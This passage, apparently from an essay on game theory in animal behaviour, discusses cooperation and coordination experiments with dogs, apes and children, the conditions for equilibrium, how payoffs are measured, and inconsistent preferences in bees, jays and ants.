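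The dogs gave up cooperating largely because it rarely got them food. In the group that could get sausage only by cooperating, the second dog to choose got food on 93 per cent of her attempts to work alone but on only about 7 per cent of her attempts at the cooperative table. Her partner was usually elsewhere, and even when both dogs were there they often failed to pull together. A piece of sausage would have had to be worth about 13 treats to make cooperation worthwhile. Dogs in this group tried the cooperative table more at first and then abandoned it, as animals learning from their own rewards should. The dogs in the 2024 experiment had learned in stages to pull with a partner, so their cooperation was much more likely to succeed from the start.

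### Who pulls the rope?

In a snowdrift game, each player would rather let the other do the work, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. The game takes its name from two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each hoping that the other will shovel. Like Hawk-Dove, it has two pure equilibria, in which one player acts and the other waits.

In 2016 Alejandro Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues gave chimpanzees a weighted tray of food that one animal could pull alone or two could pull together. The chimpanzees cooperated in 70 per cent of trials on average, and waited longer before pulling when the tray was very heavy. In *Chimpanzees, bonobos and children successfully coordinate in conflict situations* (2017), Sánchez-Amaro, Duguid and colleagues tested ten chimpanzees and six bonobos with a rotating blade. The animal that pulled the blade got one piece of fruit and its partner got four. If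 neither pulled within 30 seconds, both got nothing, and if both pulled at once they could lose everything. In a second condition, the puller got four pieces and the partner got one. Each ape faced its partner across the platform and had 64 trials with each of two partners.

The pairs obtained food in 98 per cent of trials and waited longer when pulling brought the smaller share. In nine of 16 pairs, one ape did nearly all the pulling in both conditions. This still divided the food roughly evenly, because the conditions occurred equally often. An ape that always pulled would get one piece in half the trials and four in the other half, and both it and a partner that always waited would average 2.5 pieces per trial.

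Simple learning could produce these roles. With a partner that never pulls, pulling is the only way to get food, and with a partner that always pulls, waiting brings food without effort. Two apes chose the better role in each condition significantly more often than chance, and 31 per cent of subjects changed how often they pulled by more than half when they changed partners. A simple learner could do the same if it paid attention to where the larger pile was and treated each partner separately.

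The 20 pairs of five-year-olds who played for tokens succeeded in 99 per cent of their 24 trials but, unlike the apes, most pairs shared the pulling. They also talked about the task in about a third of trials, whereas the apes almost never communicated. Pairs can therefore succeed at similar rates while coordinating in different ways. *Chimpanzees and children avoid mutual defection in a social dilemma*, a later study, reports another success for both species.

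### Games without talk or a choice of partner

These differences matter for an objection the behavioural ecologist Ronald Noë raised in 2006. Animals that cooperate in the wild can often signal to each other and choose their partners, but experiments usually give them a fixed partner and a task that leaves little room for communication. Failure in such a game may show only that the experiment removed the animals' usual means of cooperating.

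An animal's choices seem to depend on its partner. In Brosnan's experiment, two capuchins showed a consistent preference with one partner but not with another, and three of the four chimpanzees that had several partners behaved differently with different ones. In the 2026 dog study, one pair of border collies both chose the cooperative table in 44 per cent of trials, far more than any other pair. Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues suggest that a good relationship between the two dogs may explain this. An animal might learn that cooperation is beneficial if it can leave an unreliable partner, but learn the opposite if it is kept in a fixed pair.

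The usual reply is that these games, although unnatural, are standardised, so researchers can give the same choices to different species. The comparison is valid only if the species also learn the game in comparable ways, and the two dog experiments show how much training can affect the result. The objection is weaker for competitive games. Martin and colleagues note that language cannot increase the players' total reward in such a game, whereas both players in a stag hunt would gain from a signal they both understood. Researchers could test the objection directly by letting animals choose their partners for half of the sessions and assigning partners for the rest.

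### Results that a simple learner does not explain

A tendency to repeat choices that were well rewarded could account for the equilibrium frequencies in matching pennies, the dogs' retreat from cooperation and the apes' fixed roles in the snowdrift game. Other results are harder to explain this way.

Wang and Kwan report that macaques playing rock-paper-scissors tended to choose the action that would have won the previous round. Suppose a monkey plays rock and loses to paper. A learner that tracks only its own rewards becomes less likely to play rock, but has no reason to prefer scissors to paper. A monkey that favours scissors must be using what it saw the opponent do. Two-choice games cannot show this difference, because an animal that loses with one option knows that the other would have won. Even in rock-paper-scissors, only the choices after a loss or a tie are informative, because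 after a win the best reply to the opponent's last move is the action the monkey just used.

*Evidence accumulation from experience and observation in the cingulate cortex* (2026) provides more direct evidence that monkeys use information other than their own rewards. Only one of two arenas yielded rewards at any time, and the two players were an actor and an observer. Both monkeys and people became more likely to switch arenas as unrewarded trials accumulated, and they learned from outcomes they had observed as well as from their own. Learning from observed outcomes is still learning from results, but the model that Lee's group fitted does not allow for it.

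In another competitive game, described in the Yale Daily News, monkeys lost a token if they chose a different target from the computer. The computer exploited their tendency to repeat rewarded choices, and the monkeys won more once they departed from that tendency. The newspaper says they were trying to understand the computer's actions, but they may instead have learned which sequences of choices tended to win tokens. That would require remembering more than a single value for each target, but not understanding what the opponent is trying to do.

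Chimpanzees with long experience of cognitive tests are perhaps the most likely to do more than learn from their own rewards. Martínez and colleagues report that such chimpanzees continued to choose stag together when they could not see each other's choices, and adapted quickly when the researchers introduced new tokens. This suggests that they understood the payoffs, but chimpanzees that had learned to look for the larger reward in any new task would do the same. Testing them with the macaques' computer partner would help to separate these explanations, because only chimpanzees that took account of their partner should switch quickly to hare when the partner almost never chose stag, and back to stag when it became reliable. An animal that averages its own rewards would eventually make the same changes, but more slowly.

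## What equilibrium concepts lose when the player is not human

Nash equilibrium may describe an animal that averages its own rewards just as well as it describes one that understands its partner. But the usual reasons for expecting players to reach an equilibrium depend on what they know and want, so we need other reasons when the players are pigeons or ants.

### Equilibrium without knowledge

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) sets out how much players need to know to be in equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player knows her own payoffs and what the others will do, and chooses the action that gives her the highest payoff. Each choice is then a best reply to the others, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know each other's payoffs, or that the others are choosing sensibly. A returning *Diacamma* leader who runs into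 a tandem leader that will not budge may come close to meeting these conditions.

Players need to know much more when they cannot see each other's choices, as in matching pennies. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy in such a game as a belief: each player takes a definite action, and the probabilities describe what the other expects of her. Two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes. Suppose Ann thinks Bea might go left. Ann knows what Bea expects and knows that Bea will choose a best reply to it, so left must be a best reply. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might take.

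With three or more players, everyone must also know that everyone knows the players' beliefs, and so on without end. Any differences between those beliefs must also come only from differences in the players' information. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* expresses dissatisfaction with this justification of Nash equilibrium even for human players.

However, these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. As Aumann and Brandenburger note, players can "blunder into a Nash equilibrium" without knowing much of anything. Selection and learning make this less accidental, as when pigeons that simply follow their food reach the equilibrium of matching pennies. But these processes do not always lead to equilibrium. One-sample players abandon a strict equilibrium in the book-exchange game, and foragers that match their choices to average payoffs can join others far too often. When players lack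 the knowledge, equilibrium is a hypothesis about where a particular process ends, and we have to test the process too.

### Where the payoffs come from

Experimenters can pay people for the outcomes of a game, or ask them beforehand which outcomes they prefer. With animals, they can control the amount of food but not how much the animal values it. When the Matcher's reward in matching pennies was four times as large on the left, chimpanzee Mismatchers went right 79 per cent of the time, close to the Nash prediction of 80 per cent. If they had gone right 67 per cent of the time, a modeller could still have made the Nash prediction fit by assuming that four units were worth only twice as much as one. That would be circular unless the same assumption also fitted other results. For example, if value grows with the square root of the amount, Mismatchers should go right 63 per cent of the time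 in the version with three units instead of four.

Outside the laboratory, a modeller who sets the payoffs after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything an equilibrium. If *Diacamma* tandem leaders near the old nest had turned back, a modeller could have made this the better outcome for both ants by assuming that a follower taken home was worth nearly as much as one delivered to the new nest. Das Bairagya and colleagues give arguments for their limits on the payoffs but did not measure them. Hammerstein and Riechert estimated what desert spiders stood to gain in eggs, so they could learn something from the unexpected fighting beside the stream.

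Marshall and Reina (2024), in *On aims and methods of collective animal behaviour*, warn that biologists can also choose the wrong quantity for an animal to maximise. Many laboratory tasks reward an animal for being correct, but in nature it usually gets the value of whatever it chose. If two nest sites are almost equally good, working out which is better may be a waste of time.

The penalty for delay can also take different forms. The *Diacamma* model subtracts a fixed amount for every second, but Marshall and Reina argue that delay in nature more often increases the risk of losing the opportunity, which reduces the benefit by a proportion. Under a proportional penalty, a deadlock that delivers no follower is worth nothing, however short it is, and any completed trip is worth more. Deadlock is then always the worst outcome, so the researchers would not need to assume anything about its length.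 With ε at 0.25, the rest of the ranking on which their argument depends also holds, provided each second of delay reduces the benefit by less than about 8 per cent.

### Relatives and colonies

Measuring payoffs in offspring avoids the problem of comparing food with time, but it does not settle what an animal should maximise. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea that selection maximises fitness has a bad reputation in population genetics, while other biologists still widely treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness.

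Relatives make the problem harder. Take the earlier Hawk-Dove game, with V = 2 and C = 4, and suppose that an animal's opponent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the same inherited strategy. A simple way to allow for this is to add half the opponent's payoff to the animal's own. The payoffs then become:

| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1.5 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 1.5 |

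Relatedness lowers the equilibrium share of Hawk from one half to one sixth if each animal inherits a probability of playing Hawk. But if each animal inherits either pure Hawk or pure Dove, a rare Hawk meets another Hawk half the time and averages 0.5 offspring, compared with 1 for the Doves, so Hawks cannot spread. The equilibrium therefore depends on what the animals inherit as well as on the payoffs and relatedness.

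*Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* is part of a dispute over whether related individuals maximise anything. Inclusive fitness counts an animal's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. The paper argues that animals maximise this quantity at equilibrium, provided it is properly defined and they can mix their strategies at random.

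In ants, it may be unclear whether the player is the individual or the colony. Marshall and Reina point out that individual *Lasius niger* ants avoid risk even when this seems irrational, yet their choices produce a colony that is indifferent to risk and maximises the food it brings in. How we judge this behaviour therefore depends on whether we treat the ant or the colony as the player.

The *Diacamma* model combines the two levels, since both leaders receive a benefit for moving the colony but each has only her own time subtracted from her payoff. If the colony is the only player, we can add the two ants' payoffs. The four outcomes in the earlier example are then worth 39.2, 7.5, 1.8 and −120 seconds. The colony should choose the first, in which both ants head for the new nest, and there is no second equilibrium to explain.

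Marshall and Reina recommend looking at the unit that reproduces, which in ants is mainly the colony. This identifies which outcomes selection should favour, but a colony can't choose an outcome directly. It depends on ants that know only what is happening around them, so a game between individuals can still be a useful model of how the colony reaches a favoured outcome, or why it fails to.

### Three meanings of rationality

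In 2006 the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a choice results from reasoning. Economists mean that it is consistent with the individual's other choices, and biologists mean that it maximises fitness. An animal can be rational in one sense but not in the others.

Nash equilibrium requires some consistency in a player's preferences, even if the player does not reason, because assigning a payoff to each outcome assumes that the player ranks the outcomes in a stable order. For example, preferences should be transitive, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

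In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir gave 15 bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they delivered. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 made choices consistent with a fixed value for each flower, although they could also have been comparing the flowers' features. If each comparison went either way by chance, we would expect about one bee in 16 to show this particular cycle. Three in 15 is more than that, but the strength of this evidence depends on how firm each bee's preferences were.

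A simple rule can produce this kind of cycle. Suppose flowers A to D get steadily deeper and contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 microlitres of nectar, and a bee takes the shallower of two flowers unless the deeper one has at least 3 microlitres more. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over D because the volumes in each pair differ by only 1 microlitre. But she chooses D over A because D has 3 microlitres more. No set of fixed values for the four flowers could reproduce these choices.

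Adding an option can also change an animal's preferences. If a jay chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and a poor third option then takes 10 per cent of the choices, A and B should fall to 54 and 36 per cent, keeping the ratio between them the same. Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that the ratio changed in both species, in favour of whichever original option was more similar to the new one. The jays even chose that option more often than before, as if A had risen above 60 per cent. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular.

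These effects do not occur with every decoy or in every species. Frog-eating bats choose consistently when an acoustic decoy is present, while fruit-eating bats change their preferences between fruits. *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* (Armand, 2026) reports that flowers without a reward did not act as decoys. Where the effects occur, they are a problem for game theory because modellers normally assume that adding an action does not change the payoffs for the existing ones. A *Diacamma* model that included squeezing past would rely on this assumption.

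### Consistent colonies of inconsistent ants

*Temnothorax* ant colonies can choose consistently even when individual ants do not. In 2009 Edwards and Pratt gave colonies a choice between two nest sites, each better in some respects, and found that adding a less attractive third site did not change the colonies' preferences. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) found that isolated ants switched their preference between two sites after experiencing an unattractive decoy, but colonies given the same choice did not.

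The likely reason, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, is that most ants in a colony know only one site and so cannot be misled by comparing sites. Suppose scouts visit every site equally often and accept A on 60 per cent of visits, B on 40 per cent and a decoy on 5 per cent. A then gains three supporters for every two that B gains, with or without the decoy. However, *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites earlier work in which colonies did better than single ants at a difficult perceptual task but worse at an easy one.

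Group decisions are not always consistent either. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled groups whose members are more likely to join an option that others have already joined. If this feedback is strong, the group may settle on the worse option because that option gained an early lead. The best feedback strength increases with the number of options, so a group well adjusted to choosing between two may remain divided among three. Adding an option can therefore change the group's preferences even though no individual compares the options. Nicolis and colleagues suggest that slime moulds choose inconsistently because their feedback is strong, and that *Temnothorax* colonies remain consistent because recruitment by tandem running produces weaker feedback.

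### When inconsistency pays

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal can maximise its fitness even when its choices are intransitive, because an option it does not take now may still protect it against bad luck later.

The same idea can explain why adding an option changes an animal's preference. Suppose a bird needs at least four seeds over two days to survive, and each day it can visit one of three sites:

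- The steady site yields two seeds 70 per cent of the time and one otherwise.
- The risky site yields three seeds 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise.
- The jackpot site yields four seeds 30 per cent of the time and none otherwise.

If the bird makes the best possible choice on the second day, its chances of survival are:

| First day's choice | Only steady and risky available | All three available |
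|---|---|---|
| Steady | 67% | 67% |
| Risky | 60% | 72% |
| Jackpot | – | 51% |

The jackpot site is a poor choice on the first day, but its presence makes the risky site the best choice, because a bird that finds nothing at the risky site still has a chance at the jackpot site later. An observer who saw only the first day's choices would think the bird irrational.

Animals may also appear inconsistent because they are gathering information. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* describes an argument by Kacelnik and two colleagues that an animal can sensibly try poorer options now and then to find out whether they have improved.

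*Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, from the University of Bristol, attributes inconsistent preferences to the time each option takes to use. An animal that prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple need not prefer the orange to the apple, because eating one fruit uses up time it could spend on another.

These arguments show that inconsistent choices can be adaptive, but not that the bees' and jays' choices were. To find out, researchers would have to remove the possible advantage, for instance by training the animals to expect that the decoy will not be available later. If the preference still changed, insurance would be a less likely explanation, though the animals might be following a rule that works well in the wild.

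### Simple rules and "as if" models

Economists often defend their models by saying that people behave as if they were maximising something. Milton Friedman gave the example of an expert billiards player who shoots as if he had calculated the angles. Animals don't need much of a brain to fit such a model. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm with 302 neurons chooses as if it were maximising utility, and that its choices pass a strict test of consistency covering both the kind and the amount of each food. This result helps to predict what the worm will eat, but it doesn't show that the worm works out which meal is best.

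Lloyd Morgan's canon, which Elwood and Arnott applied to fights, favours the simpler mental process, but it is not always obvious which process is simpler. Czaczkes (2022), in *Advanced cognition in ants*, notes that small artificial neural networks can distinguish concepts or numbers, so there is no reason to assume that associative learning needs a smaller brain. Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?*, think the contrast between associative and rational explanations is unclear and distracts from the question of what each animal can do.

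In some ants, planning is hard to distinguish from following inherited rules. These ants drop bits of soil or leaf into liquid food, and the soaked pieces are later carried home, often by other ants. An ant that finds the food has to leave it uneaten and remember where it is while she looks for a tool. Czaczkes says that this could reasonably count as simple planning, but that a few inherited rules would also be enough: if you find liquid food, remember the place and look for a tool; if you find a tool, go back.

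The canon is more useful when both explanations make definite predictions. Biologists had proposed that *Temnothorax albipennis* scouts compare nests directly and hesitate longer before recruiting to poor ones. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, showed that scouts need only recruit to a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. But a decoy should not influence a scout with a fixed threshold, and it did influence Sasaki and Pratt's isolated ants. The threshold rule may be enough to explain colonies' choices without fully explaining those of individual ants.

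Calling an ant procedurally rational adds a testable claim only if the procedure rules out something that other explanations allow. One-sample choice, in which an animal tries each option once and keeps the better one, meets this condition when the options do not react to the animal. Suppose feeder A always holds three seeds, feeder B holds two seeds 60 per cent of the time and five otherwise, and feeder C holds four seeds 60 per cent of the time and one otherwise. Birds using this procedure to choose between two feeders will pick A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 64 per cent and C over A 60 per cent, so one-sample choice can produce an intransitive cycle.

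Basic one-sample choice cannot violate regularity. An option that comes out best of three must have beaten both of the others, so adding a third option can never make either of the original two more popular. The grey jays' behaviour therefore rules out this procedure as an explanation for their preferences. The choices of the isolated *Temnothorax* ants are also hard to explain this way, unless many of them chose the decoy. Neither result establishes how *Diacamma* leaders choose on a bridge, but a similar test with nests or food could show whether they use the procedure at all.

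### Rational players with distorted perceptions

*Perceptual rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) replaces the assumption that animals follow simple rules with the proposal that they play the Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it. Their perceptions can be wrong, and selection acts on those perceptions through the true payoffs.

Salahshour applies this to a public goods game. Suppose five players can each contribute one unit, and the total is tripled and shared equally. Each unit returns 0.6 to the player who contributed it, so a player who sees the game correctly keeps her unit, but one who misperceives the return as 0.7 and the cost as 0.5 contributes it.

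In a second version, players also take account of how others in the group perceive the game. If a player's perceived net benefit is A, the average among the others is B, and s is the weight she gives to them, she contributes when

(1 − s)A + sB > 0.

An individual with A at 0.2 and B at −0.3 contributes only if s is below 0.4. When these traits evolve in the model, individuals develop consistent differences in behaviour. This diversity often reduces contributions, especially when the temptation not to contribute is strong.

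The proposal resembles Leimar and McNamara's model, in which learners reach the equilibrium for a cost they perceive wrongly. It could explain why selection maintains a mistaken view of a game. But in the simpler version, a player with a favourable perception behaves exactly like one that has inherited the rule "always contribute". Any choice is also rational under some perception, so a modeller can adjust perceptions after the fact as easily as payoffs. The second version is easier to test because it predicts that the same animal will behave differently in different groups. However, animals usually see what others do rather than how others perceive the game.

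Researchers could test the idea more directly by measuring perception in one task and using it to predict behaviour in another. For example, if *Diacamma* leaders give way because they overestimate the harm of delay, they should also be unusually reluctant to wait when no other ant is involved.
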